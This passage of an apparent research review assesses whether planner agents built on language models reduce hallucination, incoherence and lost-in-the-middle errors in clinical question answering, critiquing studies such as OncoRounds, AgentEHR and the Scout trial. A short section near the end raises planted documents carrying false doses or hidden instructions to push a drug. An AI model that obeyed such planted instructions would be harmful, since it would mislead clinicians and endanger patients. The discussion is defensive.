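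Even a real difference might not come from planning. The Copilot also had carefully prepared documents, separate stores and summaries, and the paper doesn't explain how the basic system's search was set up. A fairer comparison would give a fixed pipeline the same stores and have it search each one once.

The grading has limits too. Das and colleagues define faithfulness as factual alignment with the retrieved text, which doesn't settle how the grader treats a claim that the text neither supports nor contradicts. They also don't specify whether the grader compared answers with the original documents or with the tools' summaries. If it used the summaries, an answer could repeat a summary's error and still get a perfect score. They acknowledge that model-graded evaluation can be inconsistent. Claude 3 Opus had lower overall scores than GPT-4, but oncologists found its answers more readable.

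Finally, the agents wrote treatment plans for the invented cases. Oncologists supplied clinical details, language models turned them into case studies, and oncologists checked that the cases were realistic. The paper includes the plans but no scores for them. The abstracts of both versions refer to success on "real-world" cases, but the discussion lists tests on real patients as future work. De Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) later tested other agents on 72 real cases in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, with mixed results for tool use.

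### What the tests did not measure

The tests cover only part of one of the three failures that the Copilot was meant to mitigate:

| Failure | Closest measurement | What a direct test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Faithfulness on 138 open questions | The same questions answered without retrieval, with experts checking each claim |
| Incoherence | None | Repeated runs, reworded questions and a check for contradictions within answers |
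| Lost in the middle | None | The same fact at different positions in the context |

Das and colleagues left models without retrieval out of the faithfulness test because those models have no retrieved text to check their answers against. The test therefore can't show whether the Copilot hallucinates less than GPT-4 or Claude alone. The researchers suggest that well-structured documents help the agent write more coherent answers, but they did not score coherence. They also argue that summaries and better search make good use of the context window, but they did not vary the length of the context or the position of the evidence.

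The tests did not measure omissions either, because faithfulness and answer relevancy both count only what the answer contains.

The developers also had a commercial interest in the results. GeneSilico funded the study, and version 2 states that all but one of the authors are its employees or partners and discloses a provisional patent filing for the design. The developers chose the tests and helped write some of the questions, though their commercial ties don't make the scores wrong.

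### From an aim to a reported result

In their first abstract, Das and colleagues say they "aim" to make language models usable in the clinic while mitigating the three failures. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) summarize the 2024 paper in fairly similar terms in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*. They write that it describes "how to mitigate" the failures, and they report none of its test results.

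The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey, goes further by describing the same design as "reducing hallucinations and *lost-in-the-middle* errors", which sounds like a measured effect. The textbook cites only the 2024 paper for this and adds no evidence. It drops incoherence but keeps the claim about lost-in-the-middle errors, which the paper never tested.

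## Whether planning reduces the three failures

Das and colleagues' tests left open whether a planner agent reduces hallucination, incoherence and lost-in-the-middle errors. The argument that it should rests on six claims:

| Claim | Failure it would reduce |
|---|---|
| The model errs because its information is missing or outdated | Hallucination |
| Search tools can supply that information | Hallucination and omission |
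| Several searches find more than one search does | Omission, and hallucination where the model would fill a gap |
| A model uses a short, selected context better than a long one | Lost in the middle |
| The model stays faithful to what it reads | Hallucination |
| A visible trace of the searches lets people catch errors | All three |

None of these claims is specifically about incoherence. A planner agent may detect that two passages conflict and search again, but its loop does not compare answers across runs. Each extra step is also another point where runs can diverge.

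### Missing information and the tools that supply it

For rare cases, missing information explains most errors. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on clinical questions that guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 scored 56.0% alone, 77.0% with one report found by keyword search, and 89.8% with the report that held the answer. Providing the right report therefore removed about three-quarters of the model's errors. The keyword search achieved most of that gain, leaving about 13 points for better searching.

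Other errors have different causes. Yang and colleagues traced none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong diagnoses to missing medical knowledge. The model misread clues already in the case, and a search would not have corrected that. The claim is safest for facts about one patient and for recent changes in treatment.

Models can be out of date even about guidelines published before their knowledge cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, perhaps because newer recommendations appear less often in training text. They then connected two models to two agent systems with search tools:

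| Model | Alone | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

Only one of the four combinations produced a clear gain. In one failure, the agent found the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents, and the model answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts between the sources. Tools helped GPT-5 more on questions about what an older guideline had recommended, where ToolUniverse raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 51.9%.

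Developers can reduce such conflicts by marking them in advance. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) does this for chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), on which major guidelines contradict each other. The system lists four known disagreements. When a question concerns one of them and the search returns opposing guidelines, the system instructs the model to present both positions. On 1,200 questions, Grok-4.20 scored 91.1% alone, 89.3% with a simpler version of the retrieval system and 95.3% with the full one.

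A small language model graded those answers. When three medical graduate students rated answers without knowing which system had written them, the underlying model alone scored 94.1% and the full system 93.6%. The simpler system scored 89.5%, so marking conflicts may have offset harm from retrieval without improving on the model's own knowledge. Because fixed rules identified the conflicts, the result provides little evidence about planning.

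### What a second search adds

Suppose one search has a recall of 0.7. A second search with the same recall, whose misses are independent of the first, finds 70% of what the first one missed:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91

More generally, recall after two searches is 0.7 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the chance that the second search finds a fact the first one missed. If both searches fail for the same reason, *q* is low. For example, a quarter of the relevant facts might be in notes that no query about HER2 treatment would match, like the invented patient's cardiac note. If each search finds 93.3% of the other facts, its overall recall is still 0.7, but *q* is about 0.16 and the two searches together reach about 0.75. Even ten such searches could not exceed 0.75, because none of them can find the remaining quarter of the facts.

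The difference is larger for a question that needs four facts, as the oncologist's does. If each fact is found or missed independently of the others, the chances are as follows:

| | One search | Two independent searches | Two searches with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall per fact | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Chance of finding all four | 24% | 69% | 31% |

Rewording "HER2 treatment options" as "HER2 therapy choices" would not remove the blind spot. A planner agent has an advantage when something it reads changes what it searches for. After it reads the term "ejection fraction" in the T-DXd label, its next search may have a *q* well above 0.7.

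*AgenticRAG* (2026) measured recall directly, though not in medicine. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the BRIGHT test set, the agent's recall, counting only the top-ranked result, was 49.6%, compared with 8.4% for a single search, and it used 2.6 times as many tokens. The agent reads documents before ranking them, so part of its gain may come from choosing better among documents that a single search would also have found.

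### Short contexts and faithful answers

A long context is sometimes better than a selected one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, cites comparisons in which models that read the whole input beat retrieval by 3.6% to 13.1% on average, at a much higher price. The evidence in those tests was usually a sentence or two, and all of it fitted into the context window. Selection could do better on long patient records.

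The best clinical evidence comes from *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on the records of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for many years. For the ten patients with the longest records, about 245,000 tokens or more, the agent agreed with experts on 75.3% of the answers, compared with 61.8% for the same model when it received as much of the record as would fit in its context. The size of this gap is very uncertain because the comparison covers only ten patients and 47 questions. The gap also may not be a lost-in-the-middle effect. The researchers filled the context from the newest document to the oldest until it was full, so the longest records probably lost their earliest notes.

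An agent's context can also become long. In *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), agents worked on artificial patient records. Sessions that ended without a usable answer used 145,000 input tokens on average, compared with 60,000 for successful ones.

Finding the right text also doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions, giving them reports compiled from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for 48 of the questions. On average, the models still got about 20% of those 48 wrong, ranging from 2 questions for OpenAI's o3 to 27 for the smallest model. The paper reports these errors as a mean hallucination rate of about 9% because it divides them by all 104 questions.

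Wind and colleagues conclude that their method reduced hallucinations, but they measured the hallucination rate only with the method switched on. Choosing a wrong answer from a list also differs from making an unsupported claim. Still, the result suggests that strong models usually use relevant text well, at least when the question has a short list of possible answers.

### A trace that people or programs can check

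A planner agent can show its searches and sources, but a reader who checks them may still miss its errors. Two specialists checked the citations in 96 of the myeloma agent's answers. The cited documents fully supported every answer that agreed with the experts, but also 50% to 62% of those that disagreed, depending on the type of question. A lack of full support is therefore a useful warning sign, though its presence is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Some of the disagreements were not errors. The haematologist who later reviewed them accepted about a third as defensible and judged the reference answer wrong in another tenth.

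The retrieved text can still help a doctor who reads it. The radiologist in Wind and colleagues' study answered 51% of the questions correctly unaided and 68% with the reports. The same person answered the same questions both times, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. A trace lists the agent's searches but doesn't show which ones it should have made and didn't.

Software can check for some omissions. Planner–Auditor, a 2026 system for writing hospital discharge plans, pairs a language model (GPT-4o-mini) with a fixed-rule program that checks whether each plan covers follow-up appointments, medication, patient education and symptom monitoring. In a simulation with 50 real patients' records, 32% of the plans covered all four when the model wrote them in one attempt. When the system could revise a draft after an internal check, 86% did, and the average time rose from 17.4 to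 19.7 seconds. The share of plans that were incomplete despite high stated confidence fell from 66% to 14%.

Those rules check only whether a category is present, so a plan with the wrong dose would pass. The developers also reran seven incomplete plans and report 100% coverage, but they chose those plans because each had failed the same test. One component is called a planner, but fixed code fetches the patient's data, so the system is not a planner agent in the sense used here. A similar rule for the invented patient could require every recommendation of a HER2-directed drug to state an ejection fraction and its date. That rule would stop an answer that never mentions her heart but might accept the copied 60%.

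### The same model with one search and with several

A fair test of planning keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only how the model gets its information. An early example is Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*. Their system has the model write several rounds of queries, each informed by earlier answers, before it answers a medical licensing question. The table compares it with three later tests. The scores are percentages, and only those in the same row are comparable:

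| Test | Model | No search | One search | Repeated search or agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, exam questions | GPT-3.5 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Wind and colleagues, radiology | Mean of 25 models | 67 | 69 | 75 |
| Moll and colleagues, myeloma records | gpt-oss-120b | 75.8 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| *ObGynLongBench*, obstetric and gynaecological records | Mean of three Qwen3.5 models | 59.6 | 58.9 | 64.2 |

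In the two tests on patient records, "no search" means the model received the record directly. The agent or repeated search did best in every row, beating a single search by 3 to 8 points.

Moll and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because it used real records and carefully prepared reference answers. Two oncologists independently answered each of 469 questions about 100 patients, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. A fourth system, which searched repeatedly but lacked the agent's specialised tools and instructions, scored 75.4%, about the same as the system given the full record. The agent beat the full-record system by 1.0 point on questions that required looking up single facts, and by 9.4 points on questions that required applying clinical criteria to several documents. On 89 questions from an American hospital, the agent again came first, with 84.9%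 against 79.2% for the system that searched once.

The agent's errors were slightly less frequent than the experts' disagreements, but more serious. The agent made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the experts disagreed on 13.6%. The haematologist classed 33 of the agent's 57 errors as clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' 64 disagreements.

The gains also took more time and computation. Wind and colleagues' method raised the average response time from 54 to 324 seconds. In *ObGynLongBench*, the agent was 5.3 points more accurate than the single search but used about eight times as many tokens per question (35,786 versus 4,308).

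Park and colleagues come closest to separating the loop from the search. On 100 artificial patients, they compared a model that received the chart and answered once, an agent that received the same chart, and an agent that had to find everything itself. For GPT 5.3, the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were as follows:

| Task | Chart supplied, one answer | Chart supplied, agent | Agent searches the record |
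|---|---|---|---|
| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Pick out evidence for a diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Infer the question behind a scan order | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Working in a loop lowered every score when the model already had the chart. Searching helped a lot with the list of diagnoses, which requires evidence from many visits, but not with the other tasks. The summary scores depend on how many key findings the model includes, so a drop in them suggests omissions. Part of the loss came from sessions that produced no usable answer within 40 actions, which counted as zero. The records contained no deliberate contradictions or documentation errors, so the test did not cover the invented patient's main problem.

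### Where the gains come from

An agent usually differs from the system it is compared with in several ways, and planning may be the least important of them. Moll and colleagues removed parts of their agent one at a time. Removing its library of instructions for different types of question lowered agreement with the experts by 3.0 points to 76.6%, only 1.2 points above the system that just searched repeatedly. Removing the plan that the model wrote before searching lowered agreement by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that most of the measured advantage came from clinical instructions that people had prepared. It doesn't show that choosing searches step by step is useless, because the model could still choose its next search from the results so far.

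Better tools explain much of the largest published gain. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4 agent for oncology and tested it on 20 simulated patients, mostly with gastrointestinal cancers. Specialists had listed 109 points that good answers should contain. Four experts, who didn't know which system had written the answers, judged that GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of these points and the agent covered 87.2%.

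The agent could measure tumours on scans, predict mutations from tissue slides, and search a cancer database and about 6,800 medical documents. GPT-4 alone had none of these tools, and a model that cannot examine a scan can't report that a tumour has grown, however well it plans. Ferber and colleagues did not test a fixed pipeline that ran the same tools in a set order, so the 57-point gain does not separate the effect of planning from the effect of the tools. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a later review, describes the result as evidence of technical feasibility, not of clinical effectiveness.

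A single well-chosen tool can have a similar effect. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes tests by Goodell and colleagues in which medical calculators reduced GPT-based agents' wrong answers from 64% to 4.8%. The calculators worked better than retrieval alone. The agent has to pick the right calculator, but ordinary software does the arithmetic.

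More computation could account for some of the remaining gains. Xiong and colleagues' repeated queries used many more model calls than a single search, and the team didn't test whether majority voting with the same number of calls would have helped as much. In Yao and colleagues' original ReAct experiment, a vote among 21 answers generated without search beat the agent on one of two tests. Outside medicine, *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared an agent with a well-tuned fixed pipeline and found neither better overall, although the agent cost up to 3.6 times as much. *MARO* (2026) cites research in which simple systems matched complex agents once the researchers took cost into account.

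A stronger model can also do part of the work. In Wind and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini coordinated the research and wrote the reports for all 25 models. Qwen 2.5-7B improved from 55% to 71%, but it was reading GPT-4o-mini's reports. The system also researched each answer option separately, and a doctor's open question has no answer options.

Stronger models seem to gain less from agents. The six largest models in the radiology test showed no statistically significant improvement as a group, although GPT-5 rose from 85 to 92 correct answers out of 104. Moll and colleagues tried their agent with five models, and its advantage was smaller for the two that did best without it. They could not send patient data to commercial models, so the result may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, neither of which appears in any of the clinical comparisons here.

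### What researchers measured and what they inferred

Higher accuracy does not by itself show that any of the three failures became less common. Fan and colleagues reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasise task scores such as accuracy and assess the traceability of evidence less consistently.

Researchers have measured hallucination directly, but mostly without a useful comparison. In Ferber and colleagues' study, experts judged 223 of the agent's 245 statements correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful. Of its 257 citations, 194 supported the statement, 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted it. The experts did not do the same count for GPT-4 alone, so the figures do not show whether the agent made fewer errors. Das and colleagues compared the faithfulness of an agent with that of basic retrieval, but only in small tests that a language model graded. The rest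 of the evidence that planning reduces hallucination is inferred from accuracy.

None of these comparisons measured incoherence in the agent's answers. Moll and colleagues ran their agent ten times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but individual answers can change while the total stays stable. Ferber and colleagues' agent pointed out contradictions in the information about two patients. This ability would help with the invented patient's two ejection fractions, but a model that notices a conflict in its sources can still contradict itself.

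The evidence on lost-in-the-middle errors is also indirect. Moll and colleagues suggest that this effect explains some of the full-record system's errors and some of the agent's errors on complex questions, where the agent had found the evidence but not combined it correctly. They did not test this by moving facts to different positions. An agent may score higher on long records because it avoids the middle of a long context, or because it finds notes that didn't fit into the full-record system's context window.

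## How planner agents fail

A planner agent has to decide what to look up and when it has enough information. If the agent in the invented patient's case stopped after reading the guidelines, it would recommend T-DXd without checking her ejection fraction, even though one more search would have found it.

### Models that stop asking

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested this decision with a benchmark called OncoRounds. A haematologist invented its 20 blood cancer cases to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final round in which genetic results and the treatment history become available. At each turn, the model either requests one item, such as a blood count, or commits to a diagnosis, a list of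 alternatives and a treatment plan. The overall score is the average of the scores for those three parts.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 32 models, with 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 40.2%. On average, the models scored 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and only 43.6% for alternatives. They also asked for less as the cases went on:

| | Outpatient | Hospital | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
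| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

Models that obtained more of the data had higher overall scores (correlation 0.69). The amount of data obtained accounts for about 48% of the variation in scores between models. The correlation doesn't prove that more requests would improve any given model, because a stronger model may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

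Invented information was rare. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale from 0 to 10, and 91.1% of the 1,008 scores were at least 6, the threshold for good clinical reasoning. A model can reason well from the data it has and still be wrong because it never requested a test it needed. But Braitsch and colleagues overstate this when their abstract calls reasoning scores "decorrelated" from accuracy, since their results show a correlation of 0.56.

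### Satisficing, anchoring and premature closure

Braitsch and colleagues describe the main errors with three terms from research on how doctors go wrong:

- Search satisficing means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. An 81-year-old man had relapsed myeloma and also a second bone marrow disease, caused by earlier treatment. GLM 4.7 diagnosed the myeloma and missed the second disease.
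- Anchoring means keeping a first impression despite evidence against it. A 70-year-old man with a lump on his ankle was taking two drugs that prevent infections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that he had HIV and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a tumour linked to it. He was HIV-negative, the drugs were routine protection after a transplant, and the lump was a relapsed lymphoma.
- Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in a 78-year-old man without requesting a single test. A blood count would have pointed to leukaemia.

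In the case of the invented patient, an agent would be satisficing if it found the 60% and never looked for another value. It would show premature closure if it accepted the 60% without looking for the original scan, and anchoring if it kept to the 60% after reading about the fall to 40%. In practice the terms overlap. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that correctly diagnosed pancreatitis in a 28-year-old man but never looked for the cause. The paper calls this premature closure, but by the definitions above it is closer to satisficing.

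Stopping early can also lead to hallucination, which search tools can't prevent if the model doesn't use them. In another OncoRounds case, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered requesting the genetic results but took the final-round instructions to mean that it had to answer. It then stated that the patient's leukaemia had an FLT3 mutation, when the mutation was actually in TP53, and recommended a drug that targets FLT3.

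The same case is a reason to use psychological terms such as anchoring and premature closure cautiously. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several conditions, warns that behaviour resembling them does not reveal a model's internal state. Gemini stopped because of how it interpreted an instruction, and GLM 4.7's reasoning about the myeloma case shows a similar interpretation. Part of the fall from 57% to 26% may therefore be due to the prompt's wording.

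### Doubts about the OncoRounds results

The standard for a correct diagnosis became stricter with each round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome" was enough in the first round, but the final answer had to specify a relapsed leukaemia, its subtype, its chromosome changes and its risk group. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 lost full credit by the end, usually because they identified the right disease but gave an incomplete diagnosis.

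This also weakens the evidence for anchoring. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 65.6% still lacked full credit in the last, while 49.2% of the correct ones kept it. The first rate is 1.3 times the second, although Braitsch and colleagues describe it as nearly twice as high. A stricter standard would raise the first rate and lower the second even if no model were anchored.

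The error labels cover only a small part of the failures. The grader found 93 errors, in 8.8% of the reasoning it examined. The labelling scheme left out incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses because other parts of the test measured them. Most of the imperfect diagnoses therefore have no labelled bias to explain them.

GPT-5 Mini graded the answers, and it agreed well with the haematologist who wrote the cases (0.80, where 1 is perfect). But it was also one of the 32 models tested. It got the highest treatment score, 70.7%, despite making only about one request per case in the final round, so it may have favoured answers like its own. The cases were few, unusually complex and all from one specialty. No doctors took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 68.1%. The models had no retrieval system or specialised agent software, and newer models have since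 replaced the leading ones.

### Checklists and permission not to answer

One way to address early stopping is to make the model meet certain conditions before it settles on a diagnosis. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of each lung disease. The profile lists the evidence the disease requires, the conditions that resemble it and the tests that distinguish them. When a model proposes a disease, a program marks each item as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A missing result counts as unresolved, not negative, and the system can respond by adding a test or delaying the diagnosis. In 188 real cases, Cao and Chen traced many diagnostic errors to requirements the model had failed to meet earlier in its reasoning.

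The Planner–Auditor study found that a checklist can make discharge plans more complete. But in VeriDx, the diagnosis the model itself proposes determines which checklist applies. For the man with the lump on his ankle, a Kaposi sarcoma checklist would have helped only if it named lymphoma as an alternative.

Other designs give the task to a second model. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a separate agent lists the missing evidence, and other agents use the list to choose the next question. Braitsch and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents assigned to argue against the group raised diagnostic accuracy from 0% to 76%. The 0% baseline suggests the cases were chosen because they were misleading, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary cases.

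If the evidence is not available, the model should decline to give a definite answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 990 multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct option from half of them, and told five models that they could abstain. The models still picked a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged abstention reduced this to about 48%. Accuracy on the intact questions fell by only one percentage point on average for four of the models, but by more for Grok 3.

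Removing the correct option tests whether a model can reject a list of wrong answers, which isn't quite the same as noticing that information is missing. The study's open-ended questions are closer to the clinical problem. When a low-risk question lacked necessary context, the models gave inappropriately definite answers 73% to 96% of the time, compared with 5% to 36% for urgent questions. The oncologist's question about HER2-directed treatment contains no sign of danger either, so a model might treat it like the low-risk ones. The study did not involve agents, which can also search again, and it doesn't show whether such a prompt would make them do so.

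### The agent's own history as a long context

More searching has a cost, because each request and result stays in the context. At the sizes in the earlier example, the final input after *n* steps has 1,000 + 2,000*n* tokens, and all the inputs together have 1,000(*n* + 1)² tokens:

| Steps | Final input | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13,000 | 49,000 |
| 27 | 55,000 | 784,000 |
| 100 | 201,000 | 10.2 million |

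Long runs are realistic. The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) are based on real consultations and required 27 tool calls on average. After 49 steps of this size, the agent's context would be longer than the median emergency chart of 2022, again with early results in the middle and similar passages competing for attention.

Braitsch and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this helps explain why models requested so little in the final round, when the history could exceed 10,000 tokens. Current models usually cope well with inputs of that length, so it is probably not the main reason, though the number of turns may matter too.

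An agent that compresses its history, as GeneSilico Copilot can, may remove a result before its importance is clear. For example, an agent that read the invented patient's ejection fraction before the drug label might leave the value out of its summary and then have to search for it again.

*AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RetroSum to prevent this. Every ten steps, the model rereads its entire history and writes a new summary in light of what it has since found. It adds the summary to the history instead of replacing the history. An optional memory supplies lessons from earlier training cases with known answers.

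Their benchmark, AgentEHR, uses real hospital records and asks agents to predict what clinicians recorded next, such as diagnoses, laboratory tests and prescriptions. Agents could take up to 100 steps, with a context of at most 64,000 tokens. Liao and colleagues compared RetroSum with ReAct, which has no summaries, and with ReSum, which replaces the history with a running summary. The average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows:

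| Model | ReAct | ReSum | RetroSum | RetroSum with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 15.9 | 16.4 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.0 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 25.0 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 28.8 |

The gain of "up to 29.16%" in the abstract is the relative increase from 16.4 to 21.2 for the smallest model. For Grok-4.1-fast, RetroSum without the memory was only 1.1 points better than ReAct, while ReSum was 2.6 points worse. Keeping the original results seems to matter more for a strong model than having a summary. All the scores are low, partly because the task is to match what clinicians did, so a sensible laboratory test that nobody ordered counts as an error.

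Liao and colleagues also reduced the context limit from 64,000 to 8,000 tokens. ReAct and ReSum got worse, and RetroSum stayed about the same. ReAct's decline suggests that losing old results hurt it more than keeping them in context, so this isn't evidence of a lost-in-the-middle effect.

RetroSum used about 420,000 input tokens per case, compared with 700,000 for ReSum and 2.06 million for ReAct. It usually finished in 20 to 40 steps, whereas ReSum often ran to the 100-step limit. Liao and colleagues also credit the savings to compressing the history, which is hard to reconcile with their description of RetroSum as keeping the full history.

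### Wrong tools, bad queries and errors that spread

Some AgentEHR runs failed because the agent kept repeating the same call or never used the tools that list valid answers. RetroSum with memory made 92.3% fewer such errors than ReasoningBank, a competing method. ReasoningBank was easy to beat, because with weaker models it reached the step limit in nearly 500 of 528 cases.

A well-chosen tool doesn't help if the model ignores its result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in medicine and four other fields. Some tasks required a tool whose result the model could not have guessed, and others required no tool. The study counted four kinds of failure: skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result, inventing a result, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The best model used tools cleanly 86.33% of the time.

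A badly formed query can be harder to notice than a skipped tool call. Many hospital systems exchange data through a standard called FHIR, which has strict rules for searches. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), one malformed search term can return an empty result without any error message. An agent that searched for the invented patient's heart scans with such a term might conclude that she had never had one. Software could reduce this risk by rejecting invalid terms, so that the agent can tell a failed search from one that found nothing.

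Valid queries can still retrieve the wrong data. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a language model classified agents' errors in working with patient records. Of GPT-5.4's errors, 27.0% were in query logic and 25.2% were in clinical interpretation. Some agents found the relevant records but confused the order of events or used the wrong hospital stay. An agent that mixed up the scans taken before and during trastuzumab treatment would make the same kind of mistake.

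Early errors matter more when later steps depend on them. If a task needs 27 calls and each is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is

0.97²⁷ ≈ 44%

This is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and correct some errors. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models in PhysicianBench, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have completed only about 10% all three times (0.46³), so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues found that failures were spread across retrieving data, reasoning and carrying out actions, so better search alone would not fix them.

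Independent checks can catch some of these errors before a doctor reads the answer. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens patients for diabetes risk, compares each report with the data behind it. Fixed rules check the risk score, the numbers, the trends over time and the guideline citations, and a separate language model checks whether the guidelines support the recommendations. The system flags problems but leaves the report unchanged, so the clinician decides what to do. These checks would catch a report that changed 40% to 60%, but not one based on the wrong note because of a retrieval error.

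### Outdated, false and planted sources

An agent can search correctly, report the result faithfully and still give a wrong answer because its source is wrong. Guidelines go out of date and notes contain mistakes. Someone could also plant a document where an agent is likely to find it, containing a false dose or hidden instructions to recommend a particular drug. An agent that searches the open web is more exposed to planted documents than one limited to a fixed set of approved documents. When an agent searches more than once, a bad result can also affect its later searches.

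Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied how outdated and conflicting sources affect single-pass retrieval in *Contradictions in Context*. They used data on 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, asked six standard questions about each, and searched for research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five models answered from the abstracts most similar to the question, those that contradicted each other most, or those that contradicted each other least. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. The models were mostly small, and an agent might respond to a conflict by searching again, so the effect may differ in size for planner agents.

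The evidence on deliberately planted falsehoods also comes mainly from models without search tools. In Omar and colleagues' test, such models often accepted invented details. Training agents to rely on their tools could make them more likely to accept false information. ToolFailBench counts ignoring a tool's result as a failure, but ignoring it would be correct if the result were a planted document.

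Javadi and colleagues recommend filters that take contradictions into account, but a filter that simply keeps the most consistent documents can remove the truth. Their measure scores each document by its average contradiction with the others. Suppose a search returns the note with the invented patient's 40% and three later notes that repeat the 60%, and each conflicting pair scores 1. The note with the 40% contradicts all three others, so its average is 1. Each note with the 60% contradicts only one of the other three, so its average is about 0.33, and the filter would remove the note with the 40% first.

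## Evidence from hospitals and clinical trials

Language models matched or outperformed doctors in several narrow tests published in 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026). In a hospital, a clinician usually reads a tool's answer before acting on it, and may catch an error or trust the answer because it has citations. The tool's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how safe it is.

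### The Scout trial

Duke Health in the United States built Scout, a tool for searching patient records. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. For a complex question, the model writes a plan and calls separate tools for notes, laboratory results, drugs and other data. If a doctor asks how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can look up when the patient took the drug, then search for results from that period. For a simple question, Scout searches the notes directly. Each claim in the answer links to the passage it came from.

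Seven senior physicians each wrote a task for their own specialty and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. The 20 participants did similar work in their daily jobs but didn't know the patients. Seven of them were attending physicians, and the rest were trainees, nurses, physician assistants and other staff. Each participant completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The physician who wrote the task then scored the finished documents without knowing who had produced them or how.

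| Outcome | Record only | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% shorter (31% to 44%) |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Completeness, 0 to 10 | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10 | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Relevance, 0 to 10 | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

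The time includes writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and checking it. Participants timed themselves and knew which tool they were using, so the size of the saving is less certain than the interval suggests. They reported less effort and mental demand with Scout but about the same frustration. They also rated their performance slightly lower, although the blinded scores were no worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they haven't found themselves.

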